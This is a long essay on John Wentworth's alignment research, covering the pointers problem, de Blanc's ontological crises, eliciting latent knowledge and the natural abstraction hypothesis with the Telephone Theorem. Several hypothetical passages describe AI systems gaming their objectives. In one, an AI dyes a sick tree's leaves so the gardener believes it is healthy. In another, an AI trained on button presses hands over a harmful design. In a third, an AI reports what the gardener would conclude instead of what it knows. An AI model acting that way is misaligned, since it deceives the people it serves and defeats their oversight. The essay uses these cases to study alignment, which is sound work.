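Here c is the initial odds of the hidden fact, gᵢ is the evidence from input i, and G converts the system's output into the final odds, all on a logarithmic scale. Wentworth thought the test suited embedded agents because one can apply it to any piece of a larger computation without first deciding where the agent ends. In a discussion that autumn, he said it gave an unambiguous sense in which some systems use a particular world-model and others don't, and that the result would hold under approximation.

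In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth recalled trying the definition on a real case, a set of equations that researchers had fitted to *E. coli* chemotaxis. He could do this because the equations to solve were linear. The problem turned out to be extremely unstable numerically, meaning tiny changes in the input produced very different answers. He concluded that the definition was badly underspecified.

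If G, c and the gᵢ solve the equation above, so do the same functions multiplied by any constant. Suppose the seismologist scores each sensor +2 when it goes off and −1 when it is silent. If the total is the natural logarithm of the odds, those scores fit a sensor that goes off in 67% of earthquakes and 9% of the time otherwise. If the logarithm is twice the total, they fit a sensor with rates of 87% and 1.6%. The seismologist does the same arithmetic in both cases. Multiplying by zero gives an empty solution that fits every system. When a reader pointed this out, Wentworth agreed that the definition needed further assumptions but was not yet sure which.

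This result counts against the 2019 programme as it stood, because Wentworth had said a theory of abstraction must provide an algorithm for finding map-makers in a territory. But it was a single test of a very simple kind of model, and it doesn't show that bacteria have no world-model. Wentworth took the failure to mean that his definition had left out constraints people rely on when they see something as an agent. One likely constraint was that the variables in an agent's world-model should correspond to things in its environment, whereas his test had allowed any hidden variable that fit mathematically.

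## The 2020 problem of values that depend on unobserved variables

Hidden variables could pass Wentworth's *E. coli* test without matching anything in the bacterium's surroundings. Such a mismatch matters more when an agent's goals refer to those variables. In 2020 Wentworth called a problem of this kind the "primary conceptual barrier to alignment", meaning the biggest gap in understanding how to make an AI pursue what people value.

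*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already described a simpler version of the problem. It considers an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms, so it faces an ontological crisis if it adopts a quantum model that may not contain atoms.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

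De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the new state determines what the agent is likely to sense. The agent has a utility function U for the states of its old model and needs one for its new model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

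A good map should let each model simulate the other. Starting from a state in the new model, one can translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The method chooses both maps to minimize

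$$\sum_x\left[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the old and new models' predictions of where action x leads, and A₀ and A₁ contain their predictions of what the agent will sense. D measures how far the translated predictions are from the original ones. (The matrix sizes in the paper's printed sensor terms don't match, so the last two terms here follow its verbal description.)

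De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, but can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five locations. The third column below gives the translated utility. The fourth applies the same map to a different goal, standing one step from the right end.

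| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one step from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect, but the map is much less reliable in the middle. An agent that moves right from location 3 will certainly reach location 4, yet with the published numbers, going through the old model gives location 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%. The ends are easy to map because the agent can sense them. The three middle locations all look the same, so a goal that depends on which one the agent is in is harder to carry over.

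De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The search could also get stuck in several places, and these results are the best of ten runs. Still, the paper formalizes the idea that an agent can keep its goal when its model changes if it has a map from the new model to the old one.

### Wanting the tree to be healthy

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers two agents instead of one agent with two models. One stands for a human, and the other is an AI that is trying to help. The human is a textbook Bayesian agent with a causal model of the world, and chooses the action a that maximizes

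$$E[u(X)\mid do(X_a=a)]$$

This is the utility the human expects from intervening to set the action variable to a. X stands for all the variables in the human's model, most of which are latent. Human values are mostly about latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people have to infer from the light and vibrations their eyes and ears detect.

People also want these things to be true, not just to believe they are. Wentworth wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. He came to this idea by thinking about bets and incentives in cases where nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight. For example, someone might pay to have their name engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. They would care whether this really happened, but might never find out if someone removed the plaque at the last minute.

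The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, an agent's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model. The wiki entry *The pointers problem* on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published the post, describes it as finding a function that maps the chair in someone's model to the chair in the real world. Wentworth also asks what "correspond" means, and how to turn the answer into an objective for an AI. He chose the name because people's latent variables feel to them like pointers to real things rather than parts of a model.

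Suppose a gardener wants a tree to be healthy, not just to look healthy. She thinks the tree is equally likely to be healthy or sick, and that a healthy tree has green leaves 90% of the time and a sick one 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). By Bayes' rule, seeing green leaves raises her estimate of the probability that the tree is healthy to 82%, and seeing brown leaves lowers it to 11%.

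An AI can leave the tree alone, treat its roots or dye its leaves green. The gardener sees only the leaves and doesn't know what the AI has done.

| AI's action | Chance the tree is healthy | Chance the leaves are green | Gardener's estimate of health, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Treat the roots | 80% | 76% | 65% |
| Dye the leaves | 50% | 100% | 82% |

An AI that maximizes the gardener's estimate will dye the leaves. An AI that maximizes the tree's health will treat the roots.

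The second column assumes that someone can say what the tree's health is, which is the harder part of the problem. The AI's model may include sap flow, root mass and every species of fungus in the trunk, but nothing called health. Many combinations of these variables would match the gardener's idea of health for most trees, but they might give different answers for an old hollow oak that is full of fungus but still growing well. If a treatment would kill the fungus and half the crown, the gardener's model may not determine whether the tree would be healthier. Wentworth makes the same point about his own examples, noting that one can contrast real utility with an estimate only if a real value exists.

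Wentworth doesn't think the problem always has a solution, since the human concept of a ghost probably corresponds to nothing in the world. But he thinks many concepts correspond to something real. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. Wentworth and Lorell later developed this idea into natural latents, a partial answer to the problem.

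### How simpler approaches fail

An AI that learns what people want by asking them could learn the wrong values, because people judge by the evidence they see. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that few people hear about. People will rank that world low if the pictures include a news report about mass graves, but otherwise they probably won't notice the genocide. The AI could then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

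The AI could instead tell people what it plans to do and ask them to rank its actions. This works for the gardener, because if she knows about the dye she will ignore the colour of the leaves. Her estimate will be 50% for dyeing the leaves and, if she understands the root treatment, 80% for treating the roots. But she needs enough computing power to work out the consequences of each action, and an accurate model that can represent the action. Someone who lived before modern biology could not have ranked a proposal to edit the tree's genes. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because people usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but this one has to be right about latent variables that may not exist outside it.

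An AI that also watched what people do would still get limited evidence about their values, because people's choices depend on their estimates of unobserved variables, and they can value things that their choices don't affect. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet, and his actions may never reveal how much. Even choices that do affect other people reveal little. If he can give a dollar to one of several people, his choice shows whom he ranked first but not by how much.

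In the comments, he gave a more general argument. For any utility function u that depends on latent variables, one can define another that depends only on the agent's observations o and actions a:

$$u'(o,a)=E[u(X)\mid o,do(a)]$$

An agent makes the same choices with either utility function. Suppose the gardener is deciding whether to treat the roots herself, and gives a healthy tree a utility of 1 and a sick tree 0. Under u′, green leaves are worth 0.95 after treatment and 0.82 without it, and brown leaves are worth 0.33 and 0.11. These average to 0.8 for treatment and 0.5 for no treatment, the same expected utilities as when she values health directly. We therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she values the tree's health or only values leaf colours differently depending on whether she treated the roots.

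Finally, the human's model might be wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had warned that an AI with a flawed model could badly misjudge latent variables such as a person's values. Wentworth thought the problem was worse, because the inputs to those values are themselves latent variables in the human's model, and the AI's designers can't choose that model. An AI that uses the human's model will predict the world badly, but the things the human cares about may not be defined in a better one.

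### A problem that remains with the boundary in place

Wentworth sets embeddedness aside by giving his simplified human a "full-blown Cartesian boundary", but all the failures above still occur. De Blanc's method also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay fixed. Both cases support an objection from a reader of the 2018 survey that a Cartesian agent could face ontological crises too. Wentworth's example extends the objection to an agent that tries to serve another agent's goals.

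The lack of a clear boundary between agent and environment can still make the problem harder. De Blanc finds AIXI's way of avoiding the crisis unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent want it to change the world, not its inputs. An embedded agent may not even have this option, since it has no fixed input channel. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could translate the utility function into every model the agent might adopt before switching it on, but this would require knowing all those models in advance, which is close to assuming realizability.

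Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the boundary also affects what an agent's values are. A Cartesian agent could say that its values are whatever its program specifies. Humans are physical systems with many possible descriptions, and different descriptions give them different values. Steiner compared the search for a person's true values to a search for the true fraction equal to pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is the right one.

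Wentworth didn't see what this had to do with Cartesian boundaries. He imagined programming a utility function into a robot. Someone could describe the robot's circuits in ways that suggest other goals, but the phrase "the utility function I hard-coded" would still refer to one thing. This is a good answer for the robot, because its programmer already has a concept that picks out the right part, but it's less convincing for humans, whom nobody programmed. Wentworth acknowledged that saying exactly what the phrase refers to in the physical robot is itself a pointers problem.

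Wentworth set aside the missing boundary but kept another feature of embedded agents, their small size. In a later review of his own post, he explained that a small agent could represent a large world the way a programmer represents an infinite list in finite memory, by storing a rule that generates it and calculating only the entries requested. The agent doesn't need to calculate its total utility either. If its utility is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ), and a decision affects only X₃, it can compare the options by calculating f(X₃) for each. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that person.

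This is a good answer to the objection that a model of the world can't fit inside the world, but it helps less with the other problems in the 2018 list. The realizability problem remains because the rule still has to be right about the world. So does the problem of logical uncertainty, because calculating an entry may take more computation than the agent has.

Embedded agents therefore have the pointers problem, but it isn't specifically about being embedded. The closest topics in the 2018 survey are ontological crises and "stable pointers to value". Demski and Garrabrant discussed the latter under robust delegation, not embedded world-models. Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Demski's earlier posts.

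### Demski's variations

In January 2021, Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* separated several problems that readers had been confusing with one another. All of them are serious because of Goodhart's law, which Demski takes to mean that an approximation to someone's values is almost never good enough to optimize.

He thought Wentworth's post was mainly about what he called ontology mismatch. An AI with an exact copy of someone's values might not be able to use them, because they would refer to things that its own model didn't contain. He thought the post was partly about "amplified values" as well. People can't examine a whole universe, so the options that look best to them may not be the best, and judging them better has to be defined.

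Other problems remain even if the AI and the human share a model. Nobody can write down all of human values, so designers need something short that will lead an AI to learn them. The AI may then learn the wrong values from the evidence, and could easily end up with a person's values reversed. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had shown that many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't help.

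An AI that is uncertain about human values might also change them into something easier to satisfy. Armstrong had suggested that the AI should plan as though it could not influence people's values. Demski objected that this could produce absurd plans. For example, if Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, but the AI has to ignore its influence on Sally, it may plan for them to react differently to the same sentence.

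His main example of ontology mismatch was depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. In the example, people who can't understand this more detailed picture want to eliminate depression, and their AI understands all the separate problems but has no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't just convince people that depression is gone, and it shouldn't go back to their cruder model, because that would make the AI less effective.

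Wentworth's approach was to look for the best translation between the two models. Demski objected that there might be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of using the least bad one. He also doubted that the people being helped had much reason to want a translation. They need to believe that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth, even when it disagrees with their own. Similarly, someone might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for work on depression to judge how depressed they are better than they could themselves. Demski proposed that an AI should use models that people believe track the things they care about.

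This has the advantage that the AI doesn't need a variable that matches the human one. But people can be wrong about which experts to trust, and their beliefs about the AI come from the same limited models that caused the problem. Demski answers that people can also examine how the AI was designed and whether it is trying to fool them. The proposal then depends on how well they can do this.

### If there are no ghosts

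Wentworth had asked what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if ghosts don't exist. Several readers didn't see the difficulty, since nonexistent ghosts can't be unhappy. Demski changed the example to show why it might matter. In his version, the people of a society try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explain honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. They then learn that ghosts don't exist.

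Even values that depend on a false belief in ghosts may not be a problem if an AI knows how people would change their minds on learning the truth. It can then act on the values they would have afterwards. It is harder when people don't trust their own reaction. They might keep all their old values without the ghosts. They might abandon everything they had justified by ghosts, and be left with little more than pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have had without the belief. Demski says they need "philosophical help" to decide, and that this is the essence of ontology mismatch.

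Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that most of what motivates people wouldn't depend on the ghosts. Someone who learned that ghosts weren't real would still want to protect their family. This is a reasonable objection to the example, and it suggests that such crises may be less destructive than they look, but it doesn't help with values that do depend on a mistaken concept. Steiner pointed out that a person who lights incense for the ghosts may also be doing it to fit in, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, an AI has to decide how much the other reasons matter.

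### Whose model the AI should use

Demski had already questioned the search for a general translation in the comments on Wentworth's post. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person will not trust plans based on that belief, even if the AI has that person's exact utility function. Demski concluded that the AI should learn how people form beliefs as well as what they value, though it should learn the way of forming beliefs they would endorse on reflection rather than copy all their mistakes.

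Wentworth agreed that some cases would have no obviously correct answer. But he thought a general method for matching models was probably possible, as long as it could report when it found no match. He expected few such failures if natural abstractions worked as he thought.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, wrote a more critical review of the post. She found the question important but "not that novel", because de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about a single agent. She also thought Wentworth had left out the fact that people learn. People's models change, so their values have to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to accept.

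Kosoy's proposed solution starts with a basic model that contains the things the person cares about but leaves much of how those things behave unspecified. Every hypothesis about the world is a more detailed version of this model and comes with a map ι back to it. If r is the reward function for the basic model, the reward under any hypothesis is r(ι(s)), where s is the state of the world according to that hypothesis. This has the same form as de Blanc's U(φ(s)), but de Blanc has to find the map after the agent changes its model, while Kosoy considers only hypotheses that already have one. Her agent can learn that it was wrong about many things, but the basic model never changes, so the solution doesn't cover someone who discovers that the basic model itself was wrong.

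The proposal uses infra-Bayesianism, the approach with deliberately imprecise hypotheses. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it is meant to analyse learning without assuming realizability. Her review thus connects the pointers problem more closely to the 2018 list than Wentworth's post does. She also mentions another version of the theory, designed for naturalized induction, that allows values to depend on latent variables, but she is unsure whether applying it to humans makes sense.

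Kosoy agreed with Demski that the AI should use the person's prior beliefs as well as their values. She said the AI could still do better than the person because it could have different sensors and actions, including access to a computer that lets it consider more hypotheses. She left open what the AI should do when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ in ways that matter.

### Knowing what people mean

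The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why the problem wouldn't solve itself, since a very capable AI would understand English and people could tell it which concepts they meant. Wentworth replied that an AI could understand the right concept without anyone having connected that concept to its objective. Suppose an AI's training makes it maximize how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

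Ngo thought this was a separate "motivation problem". An alien that fully understood human happiness but didn't care about it would pose a quite different difficulty from working out what a child who believes in ghosts is referring to. Wentworth answered that the pointers problem includes specifying what one wants well enough that an AI could be made to follow the specification, but not making the AI follow it.

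Ngo was right that this goes beyond the problem as the post defines it, which is only to find what a person's latent variables correspond to. An AI that understands English might do that for many concepts without giving anyone a usable objective, and it might not do it for all of them. Adam Shimi, another participant, pointed out that physicists have used words such as "gravity" for rather different things in successive theories, and that an AI could do the same with human words.

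After GPT-4's release, another reader argued that language models had more or less solved the problem, because an AI-controlled robot asked to pass the butter will pass the right butter. This is good evidence that an AI can learn many ordinary human concepts. But the person asking can see the butter and check that the robot has passed it, whereas the gardener can't see the tree's health. She needs the AI to act on the tree's health even when it could satisfy her more easily by changing the leaves.

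Research on eliciting latent knowledge studies the closely related problem of how to get an AI to report what it knows about something that people can't observe. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, devoted its first technical report to this problem, citing Wentworth's post. In the garden, an AI might know that it had dyed the leaves of a sick tree. If its training rewarded answers that the gardener believed, it could learn to tell her what she would conclude from the leaves instead of what it knew. An honest answer would help her judge the AI's actions, but giving one would still require some way to match her concept of health to the AI's more detailed model.

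### The problem in 2026

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, begins with a human and a robot looking at a tree. It asks whether they both think of the tree as a thing, and whether they'll be talking about the same thing if they discuss it. For a concept to "bind to reality", it has to help its user make correct predictions about new examples. The post still addresses Wentworth's question about what concepts correspond to, and a footnote mentions his point that some things people value may not exist. But it is more concerned with understanding and communicating with AI systems than with defining a utility function.

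The post also describes the minds in question as embedded agents, without the clean inputs and outputs that Wentworth gave his simplified human in 2020. It mainly criticizes him and Lorell for reusing the same few examples, such as dogs and gases, and rarely discussing anything like friendship or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls, oranges and a particular dog to monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubted that even "chair" would pass, because chairs may have nothing in common except that a person can sit on them.

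In August 2026 Gunnar Zarncke published *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, which tries to sort the field's research by the problems it addresses. He places the pointers problem under value learning, along with eliciting latent knowledge, which he calls "one latent-readout slice". He treats embedded agency as a separate problem about whether the boundary between an agent and its environment is drawn in the right place. He also treats whose values count as a separate question, though he says researchers often include it in the pointers problem.

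This is one person's classification, made with help from language models, and Zarncke revised it later that month after readers criticized it. But it separates two questions that Kosoy had considered very similar. It puts translating a person's values for an AI under value learning, and De Blanc's question, whether a goal survives when an agent rebuilds its own model, under a heading about whether an agent can trust a successor it can't fully check. Zarncke connects that heading to robust delegation in the 2018 survey.

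## The 2021 hypothesis that different minds learn the same abstractions

The pointers problem would be much easier if an AI's model of the world already contained the things people care about. In April 2021, Wentworth's post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* announced a project to find out whether it would. The post claims that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, so a short summary can hold all the information that does, and that people's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind. It also claims that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts.

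In 2019 Wentworth started from an agent too small to store its world, and asked what its map should leave out and which questions the map could still answer. In 2021 he asked instead which summaries the world makes available to any mind living in it. The agent's small size remained in the argument only to explain why minds have to summarize at all. He gave the pointers problem as the reason for the project, and none of the experiments he planned in the 2021 post involved an agent that models itself.

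### Information at a distance

Information at a distance is the information that one part of a system provides about parts far away in space, time or number of causal steps. For example, someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose the streets in each city almost separately, because the route through San Francisco affects the drive in Los Angeles only through a few facts, such as when the car arrives.

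Wentworth's examples are mostly mechanical. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all anyone needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. An engineer can model a resistor with the rule that voltage equals current times resistance, because knowing how its molecules move wouldn't improve predictions about the far side of the circuit. If balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, even a small uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can say where any of them is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain predictable because they never change.

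The details still have effects. A butterfly's wings may alter the path of a hurricane, but nobody can use this to predict the hurricane without knowing what all the other butterflies are doing. Which details help with prediction also depends on what else exists. A tree's DNA contains a lot of information about distant trees of the same species, but if that tree were the last of its species, most of its DNA sequence would contain no information about anything far away.

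Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each.

| Claim | Content | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information relevant far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and measure how much information reaches distant parts |
| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Run the same kind of simulation and see whether people recognise the summaries |
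| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries | Train predictors or agents in a simulated world with known abstractions, and look for those abstractions in what they learn |

Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical. He hoped to prove theorems about the third, but wasn't yet sure how to state them. The first obstacle was computation, because finding the summaries by brute force means averaging over every possible value of all the noisy variables in between, so he planned to begin with faster algorithms. The ultimate goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard form. The final test would be to run it on the real world and see whether people recognised the abstractions it found. He expected to spend at least six months on the project, with money from the Long-Term Future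 Fund.

In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader distinguished two versions of the claim. The weaker version is that the world allows useful abstractions. The stronger is that each thing has only one natural abstraction, so people and AIs will use the same one. Alignment becomes much easier only if the stronger version is true, and the reader thought that competing schools in science were evidence against it. Wentworth's sled example supports only the weaker version. It shows that a scientist can predict a sled's speed from about a dozen variables out of billions, but not that every scientist would choose the same dozen.

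Another reader complained that the post didn't explain what result would count as failure, and this remained a problem. A later post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues against the whole hypothesis. When a critic pointed to systems that use different abstractions, supporters didn't accept them as counterevidence, and the critic asked what they would accept.

### The Telephone Theorem

In August 2021 Wentworth published his main mathematical result on information at a distance in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. One whisper may lose only part of the information, leaving a listener unsure whether the word was "dish" or "fish". After many whispers, almost nothing remains except what nearly every player passed on nearly perfectly, such as the rough length of the message.

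Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions. Each version depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits that the nth version reveals about the original, on average. At each step,

$$I(M_0;M_n)=I(M_0;M_{n+1})+I(M_0;M_n\mid M_{n+1})$$

The last term is the information lost in that step. It can't be negative, because passing a message on never adds information about the original. The total can't fall below zero either, so if the message started with a finite amount of information, the losses must shrink towards zero. Whatever information is left after many steps passes through each further step almost perfectly.

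The theorem also describes how information can pass through a step without any loss. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that someone who hears the nth version should assign to every possible original. If the next version reveals exactly as much about the original, then

$$f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

with probability 1. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. For example, if every player whispers a message of exactly the same length as the one they heard, this constraint carries information about the original length down the whole line.

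In a simple example, a message has two bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The first bit never changes, and the second has a 10% chance of flipping at each step. After n steps, the second bit differs from its starting value with probability pₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, and the information it carries about that value is 1 + pₙ log₂ pₙ + (1 − pₙ) log₂(1 − pₙ).

| Steps | Chance that the second bit differs from its start | Bits the first carries about its start | Bits the second carries about its start |
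|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 34% | 1 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 45% | 1 | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 49.4% | 1 | 0.0001 |

Someone who sees the state after one step knows the first bit and can guess the second with 90% confidence. Someone who sees it after twenty steps still knows the first bit, but their guess about the second is hardly better than a coin toss. In the limit, f contains only the first bit.

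In a physical system, the messages are layers of matter. Suppose someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air across the kitchen. Anything they learn has to pass through every layer of air in between. They can correct for a regular drop in temperature from one layer to the next, but not for unpredictable currents. The layers can also be moments in time. For a box of gas, each message is the state of all the molecules at one moment, and only the quantities that never change survive.

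This was useful for Wentworth's project because looking for quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next takes much less computation than working out how all the distant parts of a system depend on each other. He also drew the stronger conclusion that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and that each agent's own ontology is an estimate of part of it, to the extent that the agent relies on natural abstractions.

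### Imperfect copies

Deterministic constraints only need to hold exactly in the limit. Wentworth called this "the big loophole" and explained it with an example about string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Suppose each cut has an independent random error of typically 1 mm. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. Any single piece is typically about 3.2 mm off the original length, because it inherits ten errors. But the average length of all the pieces is typically only about 1 mm off, and further rounds hardly change it. This is because the errors added in round k contribute 1/2ᵏ square millimetres to the variance of the average, and these contributions approach a total of 1 as the rounds continue.

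Successive averages are never exactly equal, yet information about the original string survives forever. Most of the information that matters in practice probably persists in this way. For example, millions of noisy copies, none of which has to be perfect, carry a species' features from one generation to the next.

A critical reader thought the mathematics was close to a tautology. The first half of the theorem amounts to the claim that predicting M₀ from Mₙ requires only the information Mₙ contains about M₀. The second half is that uncertainty about M₀ can't keep growing forever. The reader also pointed out that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and summarizes the distant variable, which is like summarizing the air across the kitchen for its information about the toaster. An abstraction of the toaster would instead have to summarize the toaster in a way that helps predict many different things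 elsewhere.

This is harsh but mostly fair. The theorem doesn't imply that the surviving information is small, either. If a message had a thousand bits and none of them ever flipped, the theorem would still hold, and the "summary" would be the whole message. In the two-bit example, the summary is short because only one bit lasts. The theorem leaves open whether the real world has few lasting quantities, which is the question the hypothesis is about.

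### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, published in 2020 before the project began, Wentworth used natural abstractions to argue that developers might end up with an aligned AI without any special effort. He put the chance of this at only about 10%.

The argument starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could use it to specify those values to another program, because nothing in the simulation marks which part of it corresponds to them. The same is true of the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet when researchers train neural networks on pictures, they often find, across a variety of network designs and datasets, that a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a network has far too little capacity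 to track molecules, so it has to use summaries, and "tree" is a good one.

He thought human values might work the same way, even if they seem messy because evolution put them together from whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce. Evolution made trees that way too, and the concept of a tree is still simple to use. He regarded "human" as a natural abstraction and values as part of that concept, much as branching patterns are part of the concept "tree". He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained only to make predictions would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

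Next, developers train the system on data about what people want. Such data are always an imperfect stand-in for people's values, since people's ratings of an AI, for example, depend on what they notice. If the data are so noisy that human values explain them about as well as the true rating process does, the system may use the compact model of human values it already has from the first stage instead of building a new model of the raters.

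For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meets both conditions. He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded, which makes 7–14% for both. He put the long-term chance at about half that, when one AI would have to help align the next.

If it did work, Wentworth thought the result would be close to a best case, because the AI would have a basically correct model of human values and would pursue them. It could then help design a successor without compounding errors. But developers would have no sure way of knowing they had succeeded. He thought the most likely failure was that they would keep a system that seemed to behave well only because it had learned to look that way.

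His 70% estimate rests largely on an analogy between human values and objects such as trees, which networks already learn to recognise. But those networks have seen many trees, and trees look the same to any observer. Their success doesn't show that networks will form a simple concept of human values, and a later objection is that value concepts may depend on the kind of mind that has them. The second stage may also get harder as AI improves, because a more capable system can better work out how people produced its training data.

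### The 2023 review

By March 2023 Wentworth had written many posts on natural abstractions, most with informal proofs. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) organized his claims and wrote the main proofs in full, after checking with Wentworth that they had understood him.

"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" (2023) separates two hypotheses that readers often conflated. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as redundant information. Either could be true without the other. The paper lists nine claims in total, including the background assumption that the universe allows good abstractions at all.

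Wentworth's three-part division leaves out the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. One mind might track a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature, while another might track only a mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus half the temperature. If minds could use any mixture, their concepts would vary continuously and there would be no single right translation between them. The division also leaves out the claim that a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it needs to, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. If that were false, an AI could use only natural abstractions and still be incomprehensible to people.

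Redundant information is information that one can recover from many different parts of a system. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any patch of it, but not how one particular atom in a distant patch is moving. Wentworth made this precise with a procedure called resampling. Given a hundred thermometers in one room, the procedure replaces one reading with a random value that is plausible given the other 99, then does the same for another thermometer, and so on. The errors of individual thermometers soon disappear, while the temperature they all measure changes very slowly. He also suggested looking for the smallest latent variable that makes all the parts independent, an idea that later led to natural latents.

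Chan fully proved the Telephone Theorem, and Lang fully proved a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, though some of its technical conditions still needed clarifying. Lang's theorem shows that if a small summary captures everything a large set of data reveals about a model's parameters, then most of the data must follow a distribution of a particular simple form. The arguments connecting redundant information to the Telephone Theorem and to the smallest latent were only sketches. Wentworth had hoped to connect Lang's theorem to natural abstractions, but he told the reviewers that his proof of the connection was wrong and that he thought the result itself had an 80% chance of being false. No theorem supported the universality hypothesis.

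Chan, Lang and Jenner also found gaps that better proofs would not fill. One is that information theory ignores how difficult information is to use, a problem that a reader of *What is Abstraction?* had raised in 2019 with the example of an encrypted summary. Two minds could therefore hold the same information without either being able to understand the other.

Another gap is that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1, each with a small independent error. Either particle's position reveals roughly where the other is, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre of mass reveals which side they are on. If the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for each particle,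 these two variables are independent, so the redundant information disappears even though the particles have not changed.

The theorems also describe what happens at infinite distance, while people use concepts at moderate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but cannot be detected from another galaxy, so an abstraction that kept only the information available at infinite distance would leave it out.

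Finally, the reviewers were worried that there had been no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. They thought researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making more progress on universality, and that Wentworth should have engaged more with their work. They advised readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for most of the main claims, which they thought were better supported by intuition and examples.

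### What Wentworth conceded

In the comments, Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said that encoding had been the main problem he had worked on for the past month, and that moving from infinite to finite distances had also been a major focus. He accepted that he had been overexcited when he called abstractability "basically proven". From his experience with physics, he had assumed there would be few deterministic constraints, but he admitted that this might not be true in general.

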